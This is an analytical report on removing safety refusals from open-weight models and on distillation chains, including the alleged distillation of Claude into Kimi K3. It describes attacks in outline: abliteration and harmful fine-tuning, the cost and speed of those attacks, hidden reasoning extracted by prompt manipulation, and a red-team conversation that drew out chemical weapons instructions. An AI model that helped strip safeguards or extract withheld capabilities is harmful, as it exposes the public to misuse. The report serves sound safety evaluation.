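General ability matters when judging an attack because careless tampering can ruin a model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered the small model Qwen3-8B to make its answers as harmful as possible, without trying to preserve anything else. Its score on a test of academic knowledge fell from 59% to 18%. Judged only by the model's harmful replies, the attack would look like a success, but the attacker would have a much less capable assistant.

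Correct answers may still be of limited use to a criminal. According to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), UK AISI tested 14 models on long tasks that imitated real crimes and found that they gave little practical help with fraud, although "uncensored" open models posed a higher risk than closed ones with safeguards.

### The Financial Times tests

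The best-known demonstration came in May 2026, when Financial Times journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison.

The article is good evidence that people without special training can quickly remove at least some refusals, but weak evidence of danger. It gives no refusal rates, and it doesn't check whether the answers were correct or test the model's general ability. The lethal dose of a well-known poison is also the kind of fact found in reference works.

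The article's largest numbers come from the developer of the software the journalists used. He told the newspaper that people had created more than 3,500 altered models with it, that these models had 13 million downloads, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He benefits if his software looks popular and effective. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people used the models, since one person or automated system can download the same model many times.

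Outsiders can count the altered models listed on Hugging Face. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000 with a keyword search. These counts support the claim that altered models have become common, but a listing does not show that the alignment removal worked, and several listings may be versions of the same model.

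Estimates of the cost of removing alignment are low. The chief executive of Alice, the company that tested models with the Financial Times, told WXXI News that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Alice sells AI security services, so it benefits from concern about the problem. Hadley cites a 2023 result in which researchers cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1% for less than $200. Some users do not have to do the work themselves. In September, SC Media reported that a start-up was selling access to a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 without refusals and did not yet have robust identity checks.

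### What controlled tests found

The most thorough test is a peer-reviewed study by Hossain and colleagues, who tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models. They scored each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. They counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on the academic test.

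At least one alteration raised each model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.64 before any alteration. Even training on harmless material raised the scores.

The study's harmfulness score would not reveal when a specific, convincing reply is wrong, which is an important weakness. The 90% rule makes this less of a problem, because a model that keeps its academic knowledge has probably kept much of its other knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues tested dangerous knowledge more directly and found that the safety gap widened as models grew from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

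| Test | Willingness to answer | Correctness | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | Altered model answered questions the original refused; no rate given | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hadley | Two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests | Not given for these two models | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | Harmfulness score above 0.74 for all 21 models | Only how specific and convincing replies were | At least 90% of the academic score kept |
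| Dombrowski and colleagues | Share of biological, chemical and cyber requests answered | Multiple-choice questions on related knowledge | Quality of replies to harmless questions, graded by another model |

None of these tests had experts check the altered models' answers to realistic dangerous requests and compare them with the original models' answers. Such a comparison would be the best evidence of how much removing alignment increases the danger, but much of it could not be made public.

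### Whether other trained values survive

Developers also try to make their models honest, cautious or fair. In Reblitz-Richardson's test, OLMo-3 judged moral scenarios about as well after losing its refusals as it did before. An AI safety expert quoted by SC Media compared altered models to "sociopaths", which does not fit this result very well. The test did not measure whether the model acts on its judgements.

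Removing refusals can also change other behaviour in odd ways. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two open models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, with versions that a third party had "abliterated", meaning that it had edited the weights to remove refusals. The models made 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall over a week. The originals never refused this task, so any difference between the versions was a side effect.

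The altered models were more optimistic than the originals. Given the same information, the altered Gemma predicted a rise in share prices 12.2 percentage points more often, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when explaining their decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's stated confidence fell by 0.008 and Qwen's rose by 0.109. None of the models showed any skill at predicting share prices.

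An altered model therefore differs from the original in more than its refusals. But these other changes had no clear moral direction and were small compared with the change in refusals. Reblitz-Richardson's and Fafuła's results are compatible, because a model's moral judgement can stay the same while its forecasts become more optimistic. Neither result shows whether an altered model is more likely to deceive its user.

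Results from a targeted edit may not apply to a model retrained on harmful material. Fafuła cites 2025 work by Betley and colleagues in which training on a narrow task produced misbehaviour well beyond that task. Anyone who claims that a model has lost its alignment should therefore say, at least in general terms, how the model was altered, and which behaviours were tested.

Setup errors can also distort comparisons. Fafuła discarded one complete run because the altered Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions. A researcher who missed the error might have attributed the difference to the removal of refusals.

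### Knowledge the model never had

A developer can limit the damage from removing alignment by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a normal collection of text and others on a version without documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

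The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers had typically overcome earlier defences within several hundred. Retraining on harmless data did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid a competing defence that the researchers had added after pretraining.

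Filtering protects much better than refusal training, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The competing defence made this harder, so the researchers combined the two. Even so, no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the information. The researchers point out that such an attacker may gain little from the model, since a person who can find the information can read it without the model's help.

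An attacker could also train for longer than 10,000 steps at little extra cost. Getting good training material may be the bigger obstacle. The documents in this experiment came from a research project that cost more than $200,000, and real weapons information would probably be harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the protection by adding false biology to the training text, but found no convincing benefit.

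Filtering seems to be better at keeping a model from learning facts than from developing tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering toxic text has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic. They suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn precise scientific facts but can produce abuse without specialised knowledge. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that models without dangerous knowledge may be too "naive" to recognise a malicious purpose.

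It is also hard to filter out hacking without losing ordinary programming, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved most of Moonshot's own cyber test after such filtering.

Distillation could undo some of this protection. If a laboratory filters its pretraining data but then trains the model on millions of replies from a stronger one, the model may learn the missing knowledge from any replies that contain it. The laboratory would have to filter the replies too, and OpenAI's experiment with cyber skills suggests that even harmless-looking replies can be enough to pass the knowledge on.

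### Training refusals to last

Developers would prefer to publish a knowledgeable model that keeps refusing harmful requests however people modify it. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train such a model, but the results are mostly poor. Hossain and colleagues tested five defended models that other researchers had published, then applied seven defences themselves to three ordinary models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

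A defence called TAR shows the trade-off between safety and usefulness. It reduced the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but the published TAR model got about 18% of the academic questions right before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format.

Some defences have worked better against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the retraining and made only 2% of the data harmful, a carefully tuned defence lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every tuned defence they tried left a score of at least 0.82. Such defences might therefore protect a company that accidentally includes some harmful examples when it adapts a model, but they would not stop someone who wants to remove the model's refusals.

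### Models with trillions of parameters

Nearly all these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that worry governments. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many parameters as the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

The available comparisons show no sign that larger models keep their refusals better under attack. Using the same kind of attack across sizes, Hossain and colleagues report a harmfulness score of 0.86 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 8 billion. For Llama, the scores were 0.93 at 70 billion and 0.83 at 8 billion. Another reason to expect similar results at larger sizes is that developers of large models also usually add refusals after pretraining. If removal works equally well on a larger model, the result is more dangerous because the larger model contains more knowledge.

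There is little evidence about removing alignment from models with a trillion parameters. Hadley cites a July 2026 paper as a demonstration of targeted removal on Moonshot's Kimi K2, which is that size, but cautions that removal at this scale is uncertain and often makes the model worse. After Moonshot published Kimi K3, he wrote that nobody outside the company could say how it would behave after an attempt to remove its remaining safeguards.

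Very large models may also refuse differently. In GPT-OSS, the reasoning model that Reblitz-Richardson examined, the reasoning trace could lead the model toward or away from a refusal. If larger reasoning models behave the same way, an edit that works on a small chatbot might work less reliably on them, or might not be needed.

Two other reports about large models do not establish that alignment was removed from the weights. CBS News reported that the security company Mindgard got Kimi K2.6 to produce instructions for chemical weapons, but Mindgard did this through a week of conversation and left the weights unchanged. The start-up that sells GLM-5.3 without refusals claims to have an altered model, but SC Media's report contains no measurements of that model.

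Any company or government with the hardware to run Kimi K3.1 Pro could test whether its refusals can be removed. Hadley wants developers to run this test before they publish a model and to release the results, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in 2025. He thinks a competent team could answer the question for a frontier open model in a few weeks.

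## Chains that developers or researchers have documented themselves

Meta, Google and DeepSeek have all published open-weight models distilled from their own larger models, along with some account of those larger models. These cases are less open to dispute than Anthropic's accusations that other laboratories distilled Claude, because outsiders can't check what those laboratories did with Claude's replies.

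These lineages can show whether the later steps in the chain have followed one another in practice. They can't show extraction, because a developer doesn't have to get past its own access controls. Meta and Google could also train their student models on the teacher model's probabilities, which a paying customer usually doesn't receive.

### Llama 4 Maverick and Behemoth

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* introduced three models on 5 April 2025. Meta published the weights of two, Scout and Maverick, and withheld those of the third, Behemoth. Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters, about five times Maverick's 400 billion. Meta described Maverick as "codistilled" from Behemoth, which means that Maverick learned from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training.

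As Behemoth worked through its own training text, it had to compute probabilities for the next token anyway. Meta could reuse these to train Maverick, and ran Behemoth separately only on text it had added for the student. The training combined two goals, matching Behemoth's probabilities and predicting the token that actually came next. In general form, such training minimises

L = −λ Σᵢ p(i) log q(i) − (1 − λ) log q(c)

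where p(i) and q(i) are the probabilities that Behemoth and Maverick assign to token i, c is the token that came next, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts. Meta changed this balance during training, but its announcement does not explain how.

Meta claims that codistillation brought "substantial quality improvements". It gives no figures for them, and no comparison with a Maverick trained without Behemoth. The announcement is therefore good evidence of which model taught Maverick, but weak evidence of how much Maverick learned from it. (Scout is a less certain case. The announcement's summary credits Behemoth with improving both models, while the detailed account mentions only Maverick.)

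Meta never released Behemoth in any form, but danger does not seem to have been the reason. In April, Meta said the model was still training. In May, Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Analytics India Magazine later cited a New York Times report that Meta had finished training the model but held it back over "poor internal performance". Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, also concludes that Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly, but he relies on the New York Times too, so his account is not independent confirmation.

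The case still matters for models withheld as dangerous. If a company used such a model to teach a cheaper one and then published the cheaper one, it could spread some of the withheld model's abilities in the same way, perhaps unintentionally.

Nobody has shown that Maverick acquired a dangerous ability from Behemoth. Meta's evidence of Behemoth's strength is mainly benchmarks in mathematics, science, languages and images, and Meta published no comparison of the two models on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Maverick is also weak by the standards of late 2026. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives it 132 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with the far smaller Qwen3-8B, while the best model scores 173. Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at release and now ranks 160th of 248.

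The last link, a version of Maverick with its refusals removed, is not established either. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3, but that is an earlier model, and Meta does not describe it as Behemoth's student. Altered versions of open models are so common that somebody has probably made one of Maverick, but this is an inference from other models. Anyone measuring refusals in such a version would have to separate dangerous requests from political ones, because Meta had already cut refusals on debated political and social topics from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2%.

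The documents therefore support the claim that Maverick was distilled from an unreleased teacher and then published. If somebody has also removed its refusals, every technical step in the sequence has already been carried out with a withheld teacher, although Meta did everything before the removal, using its own models.

### Gemma's unnamed teachers

Google has distilled its open Gemma models for several generations without naming a teacher. *Gemma 2 (2024)*, a report by Google DeepMind, describes models with 2 and 9 billion parameters that learned from a larger one, and mentions in passing distillation "from 27B to 9B". Google also trained and published a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters, so the teacher may have been that model rather than a withheld one.

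Unlike Meta's announcement, the report includes a comparison with a student that had no teacher. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, once from scratch and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The first averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks and the second 67.7. Since the model size and amount of text were the same, the teacher probably accounts for the 7.4-point difference. This is good evidence that distillation improves general ability, but the comparison omits the teacher's own score, so we can't calculate how much of the gap between the untaught student and the teacher was closed.

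Google distilled every size of Gemma 3, the next generation, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The report identifies the teacher used in the later stage of training only as "a large IT teacher", where IT stands for instruction-tuned. Google designed Gemma 3 alongside its closed Gemini models, so a Gemini model is the natural guess. Even if that guess is right, the teacher could be a model that Google was already selling or one that it never released.

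The report is more forthcoming about the method. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, and Google used only a sample S of 256 at each step, drawing likely tokens more often. It then rescaled the teacher's probabilities so that those in the sample added up to one:

p̃(i) = p(i) / Σⱼ p(j), for i and j in S

The student then learned to match these probabilities. An outsider would not have had them, so the Gemma models' success does not show that an outsider could have distilled the same teacher as well.

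Google also tested whether a larger teacher is better. Earlier studies had often found that small students learn more from a smaller teacher. Google found the same when training was short, but students learned more from the larger teacher when training was longer. A laboratory with little computing power may therefore gain less from a withheld frontier model than one with enough for a long training run.

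The newest report, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), still does not name a teacher model, though it calls provenance "paramount" for open models. It describes both stages of training as similar to Gemma 3's, so Google probably used distillation again, but readers have to infer this from the Gemma 3 report.

According to all three reports, Google filtered out "mistaken self-identification data", meaning examples in which a model misidentifies itself. If a teacher's replies contained its name, this filter would probably have removed them. Asking a Gemma model who made it would therefore reveal little about its teacher, even though Google openly describes the distillation. A laboratory that wanted to conceal distillation could apply the same filter.

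There is no sign that the teacher passed on dangerous knowledge to Gemma 3. Google tested Gemma 3 with multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and rated the model's knowledge as low. It also expected the release to have a "negligible effect" on overall risk, because larger and more powerful open models already existed. But Google published no matching score for the teacher, so the test can't show how much of the teacher's knowledge Gemma 3 picked up.

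The evidence for the last link is better for Gemma than for Maverick. The Irish Times reported that an altered Gemma 3 answered harmful questions in tests for the Financial Times, and that Google responded that alignment removal is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". The study of Polish share predictions used an altered Gemma 4, so one is also public, but the study measured its forecasts and not its refusals.

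Google tested the original Gemma 4 models without external safety filters and reported very few violations of its policies, so any caution the models showed came from their weights.

### DeepSeek's R1 and its six students

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a reasoning model, R1, and six smaller models. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how it trained R1 and then used it to teach the smaller models, which were based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models and had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters.

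DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train the student models, according to *R1dacted* (2025), a study of political censorship in R1. It reported that the students did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Most of the campaigns Anthropic has described involved more than 800,000 exchanges. An exchange is not the same as a training sample, and R1's traces were available in full, but the comparison suggests that the accused laboratories could have collected enough text to improve their models noticeably.

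The origins of R1 itself are disputed, though its distillation into student models is not. DeepSeek writes that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It denies deliberately adding synthetic data during pretraining, but a laboratory can also distil a teacher at later stages. The US agencies accuse DeepSeek of using several American models as teachers.

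At least part of R1's ability seems to have come from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used this method alone to train a related model, R1-Zero, rewarding it for correct answers without showing it worked solutions. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, much of the skill of models distilled from R1 may come from a method that doesn't need a closed model as a teacher.

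DeepSeek's openness also lets researchers study what happens to refusals in the student models. *R1dacted* describes testing all six students on 10,030 politically sensitive prompts. One answered a question that mentioned Tiananmen Square with a stock reply in which it wrongly introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, its teacher. This mistake suggests that it learned the evasion from the teacher's text, which is a small piece of evidence that specific refusals can survive distillation.

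Refusals of dangerous requests were less reliable. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter student fully refused only 26.5% of unsafe prompts on XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests. Extra safety training raised this to 81.0%. On WildChat, another set of prompts, full refusals rose from 49.6% to 67.8%. The retrained models kept their general abilities but refused slightly more harmless requests.

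*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that, of the six students, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was generally the best at refusing risky questions and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the worst. All six had the same teacher, so the teacher alone did not determine how well a student refused. The model each student started from probably mattered, although these two also differ in size.

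*RealSafe-R1* measures the effect of adding refusals, the opposite of alignment removal. Nobody seems to have published an equally careful measurement of an R1 student whose refusals were removed. DeepSeek warned that further fine-tuning of a public model could undermine its protections. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and claimed much better safety when its external controls were running.

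Anyone could download R1, so nobody needed to distil it to access its abilities. Researchers could therefore learn little about withheld abilities from even a perfect measurement of an altered student.

### Experiments that join several links

Researchers have transferred a dangerous ability between models in the laboratory, which none of the three families shows. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* reports that an open model fine-tuned on the outputs of safeguarded models closed about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry tasks.

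This is the most direct evidence that a safeguarded model can pass on some of what its safeguards are meant to withhold. The 71.1% figure from the same work comes from a narrower comparison, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in warning about distillation, but the result is also awkward for the company because it exposes a limit of safeguards like its own. The study covers one area of chemistry, and doing well on test tasks is not the same as being able to make a weapon.

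OpenAI's study of cyber skills also linked a closed teacher model to a student, but it had no student trained without the teacher for comparison. Researchers in both studies carried out the distillation to measure a risk, and neither study is evidence that an outside laboratory has done the same.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI examined the end of the chain before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, by trying to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train one version on biological threat tasks with access to a web browser, and trained another on hacking competitions in which the model had to find hidden text. The company then compared the results with other open and closed models.

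This is a harder test than checking whether an altered model still refuses. A criminal could remove the refusals and then train the model for a particular crime, so a developer that tests only the first step may underestimate the danger.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was itself below the "High" level in the company's risk framework. The altered model may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

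The result deserves some weight because OpenAI used its own training systems, which it calls "field-leading", and few criminals could have done better in 2025. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and an internal group reviewed the tests. OpenAI sensibly did not release the altered versions, so outsiders can't examine them.

The test result can also go out of date, because the weights will stay public while training methods improve and stronger models become available as teachers. Someone could now train gpt-oss on replies from a model that did not exist in August 2025, and the old result would not show how dangerous that version was. Developers could repeat the test every year on models they have already published, and warn people who need time to prepare.

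The result also does not carry over to every open model. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI had kept some dangerous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, and a model trained without such filtering might become more dangerous after the same treatment. Even a low score would not settle whether abilities can leak from a withheld model, because the experiment tested misuse of published weights and did not trace what gpt-oss had learned from any particular teacher model.

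### The documented lineages compared

No lineage in the table has good evidence in every column. "Not established" means that the sources discussed here do not settle the point.

| Lineage | Withheld teacher | Distillation | Student's weights public | Refusals removed | Dangerous ability passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Developer's statement: Behemoth, unreleased | Developer's statement | Yes | Not established, but likely from experience with other open models | No public evidence |
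| Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) | Not established; the teacher may be open | Developer's statement, supported by a comparison without a teacher | Yes | Not established | No public evidence |
| Gemma 3 | Not established; teacher unnamed | Developer's statement | Yes | Published experiment, without refusal rates | No public evidence |
| Gemma 4 | Not established; teacher unnamed | Inferred from the developer's description of its training | Yes | Altered version public; no refusal rates | No public evidence |
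| DeepSeek's R1 students | No; R1 is open | Developer's statement | Yes | Not established; published tests cover the original students and safer versions | No public evidence |
| Students in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* | Published experiment: safeguards blocked some uses | Published experiment | The original models were open | Not established as a separate step | Published experiment, in one area of chemistry |
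| gpt-oss | Not part of the test | Not part of the test | Yes | Developer's own test; altered versions kept private | Not part of the test |

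## Kimi K3 and GLM, the nearest public candidates

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 are the closest public candidates for the complete path. Meta, Google and DeepSeek distilled their own models, but Moonshot and Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) are accused of distilling other companies' models, and they then released models that anyone can download. The accusation against K3 is better known, but the GLM-5.3 case is more worrying in one respect, because Anthropic says Zhipu deliberately targeted the cyber skills that Claude Fable 5's safeguards withhold.

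### The dates

Moonshot presented K3 in July as a match for leading Western models such as Fable 5. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that critics immediately said Moonshot had caught up by distilling those models. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios of the White House alleged specifically that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Fable. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI*, he said more broadly that the government had information that K3 came from Anthropic's models. The two versions differ substantially because Moonshot had been collecting replies from other Claude models for months, while Fable was new.

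| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5; access then stops for part of the month |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns; OpenAI's records of attempts to extract its models' reasoning begin |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces K3 and offers it as a hosted service |
| 22 July | Kratsios alleges that Moonshot distilled K3 from Fable |
| 23 July | The British and American AI institutes publish their cyber tests of K3 |
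| 24 and 25 July | The attempts against OpenAI's models peak |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |
| August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights for two weeks |

Fable 5 launched 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, but was unavailable for some of that time. The announcement came 15 days after Fable's return. If Moonshot kept training K3 until it published the weights, the two periods grow to 48 and 26 days, but the published model would then differ slightly from the one announced.

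In that time Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's replies, clean them, train on them and test the result. Moonshot is very unlikely to have built K3 from them, because pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters almost certainly takes months. Fine-tuning is much quicker. DeepSeek fine-tuned the six models distilled from R1 on about 800,000 samples, and a laboratory already training on Claude's replies could have added some of Fable's in the last weeks before a launch.

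The short window therefore makes Fable very unlikely to be the main source of K3's abilities, though it could have been a late addition. The window does not make distillation from Claude Opus any less likely.

### What Moonshot collected from Claude

Anthropic first described a Moonshot campaign in February, almost five months before K3. It said the company had targeted agentic reasoning, programming, computer use and vision, and had later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The September report adds over 23 million exchanges between May and July. If Moonshot sent them at a steady rate, it had ample material before it announced K3, with about 19 million exchanges, including nearly 4 million from the 15 days after Fable's return.

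It is less clear which Claude model answered. Anthropic says that over one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests, the vast majority of them to Opus, through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Those requests are only about 1.3% of the 23 million, and Anthropic gives no breakdown by model for the rest.

Anthropic says that only one of its cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it mentions Fable only in the Zhipu case. This implies that the Moonshot campaign it describes did not involve Fable.

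Anthropic published this some weeks after Kratsios made his allegation. It had strong commercial reasons to support him, yet its description of Moonshot's campaign mentions neither Fable nor K3. Anthropic writes that Moonshot extracted reasoning traces to train "its models", whereas for Alibaba it lists three generations of Qwen. Anthropic may have been careful because of an open investigation, but the simpler explanation is that its logs did not support the stronger claim.

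The NSA, CISA and FBI do say that Moonshot used Fable data for K3, and both accounts could be right if Moonshot got conversations with Fable from a reseller. Anthropic's logs would then show the reseller's customers asking ordinary questions, with nothing to connect them to Moonshot. Anthropic mentions that Moonshot also worked on transcripts of Claude's reasoning "harvested through other means". An intelligence agency might know about such a purchase, but the three agencies have published no record of one.

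According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the US administration treats small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development, but calls it theft when a company does it on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts or other evasion. By this definition, Moonshot could be guilty even if K3 had learned very little, because the offence lies in how the company obtained the replies.

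The three agencies go much further, writing that such campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, as CyberScoop reports. A count of exchanges cannot support that claim, because it doesn't measure how much the student models gained.

### OpenAI's July case

In its own September account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. It says the operators obtained the hidden reasoning by manipulating the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations. TecnoAndroid reports that the same kind of prompt came from a group of more than 15,000 accounts.

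This is weak evidence about K3, mainly because of the dates. Tom's Hardware reports that activity began at a low volume on 1 July and that the large spikes, with about 16,000 requests, came on 24 and 25 July. By then Moonshot had been offering K3 to customers for more than a week, and it published the weights on 27 July. Two days is too short to train a model of this size on newly collected reasoning traces and release it.

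The volume was also small. Sixteen thousand requests are 2% of DeepSeek's 800,000 training samples. OpenAI blocked the campaign completely by 28 July.

The link to Moonshot is uncertain. OpenAI attributes a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Activity on one employee's account is not necessarily a company project, though a coordinated campaign by several employees would be hard to explain any other way.

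Whatever the July campaign recovered could matter more for a later Kimi model than for K3. It is unknown whether Moonshot has used it for such a model.

### How much K3 resembles Claude

Soon after the launch, users reported that K3 had introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* cites a study by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that found the same thing by supplying the start of K3's reply and letting the model continue. A model may name itself differently when its reply is started for it than in a normal conversation, so the result doesn't measure how often customers would see K3 call itself Claude.

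Some of the users' reports may describe Claude rather than K3. Until 27 July people could reach K3 only through a hosted service, and Anthropic alleges that Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude.

The persona study also tested whether K3 has a separate Claude character that a prompt could bring out. It found none, since telling K3 that it was Claude changed neither its style nor its behaviour. This could mean, as the study suggests, that any Claude material in the training data had merged into K3's one default character, but a model trained on very little Claude material might behave the same way.

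K3 matched Claude's safety profile on the study's test items, but the other Western frontier models did too. The match is therefore poor evidence that K3's cautious behavior came from Claude.

The strongest behavioural evidence comes from the group that recovered hidden reasoning from American models. TecnoAndroid reports that when K3 was given 1% of a reasoning trace by Claude Opus 4.8, both its reasoning and its final answer moved clearly towards Claude's style and vocabulary. Certain passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning were up to about a million times easier to obtain from K3 than from the next closest model.

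A factor of a million sounds conclusive, but its meaning depends on the length of the passage. A model's probability of producing a whole passage is the product of its probabilities for each token, so small advantages multiply. If K3 is a million times likelier than another model to produce a passage of n tokens, its average advantage per token is

r = 1,000,000^(1/n)

For a passage of 100 tokens, r is about 1.15, so K3 would need to assign each token a probability only 15% higher, on average, than the other model does. For 1,000 tokens, the figure is 1.4%. A consistent advantage is still informative, especially if the comparison model is equally capable. But "up to" means the number describes the most striking passages, and a stronger model may predict good reasoning better regardless of who wrote it.

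Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, told The Stack (*Stolen valor*), "There's no proof, we just observed interesting model behavior," though he thought the behaviour was consistent with distillation. The same research also implicated GLM-5.2.

The K3 result concerns Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was selling to the public. Fable's reasoning may well resemble Opus 4.8's, since the same company trained both. To support the allegation about Fable, a test would have to show that K3's reasoning matches Fable's better than Opus 4.8's.

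### Other explanations for K3's strength

K3 is nearly three times the size of Moonshot's earlier trillion-parameter K2 models. It came within three points of Fable 5 on general ability at a much lower cost per task, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

Kimi K3 also reached the top of a programming leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A model that only imitates another should not outperform it, and Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenges the belief that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

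The argument counts only against training by imitation alone. A laboratory can train a student on a teacher's replies and then improve it with reinforcement learning, and the student may well then surpass the teacher on some tasks. Arena also ranks models by users' votes, and the early imitation studies found that people mistook a familiar, confident style for ability. If K3 did learn Claude's style, the style alone could have won it some votes.

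In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi says that distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", clearly contributed to K3 but doesn't come close to fully explaining it. After allowing for K3's unusually good benchmark results, he doubts that it is much better than expected for a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index put K3 exactly on the trend for Chinese models.

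On-trend performance is evidence against a sudden gain from distilling Fable in the last few weeks, but not against distillation in general, because the trend for Chinese models may already include the effects of distillation.

Moonshot's denial that distillation created K3 is compatible with Zvi's view if the company meant that distillation was not the main source of K3's abilities. This middle position seems the most likely on the available evidence. K3 probably learned something from Claude Opus and probably little, if anything, from Fable. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much worse K3 would be without what it learned from either model.

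### K3's cyber skills

Fable 5's safeguards withhold help with cyberattacks, among other subjects, so K3's cyber skills are the natural place to look for leaked abilities. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hosted version of K3 together before its weights were released, and CAISI (2026) published the results. They switched off the American models' external safeguards, so the comparison includes abilities the public cannot normally use.

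| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score | 24% | 32% | significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target | none | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated corporate network, average step reached of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The GLM-5.2 entry on full control comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Full control, technically called arbitrary code execution, is the most serious result an exploit can have. The leading American models achieved it on about half the tasks, while K3 achieved it on none.

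K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the best closed models. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if given initial access, though the simulated network contained an intentional route for the attacker.

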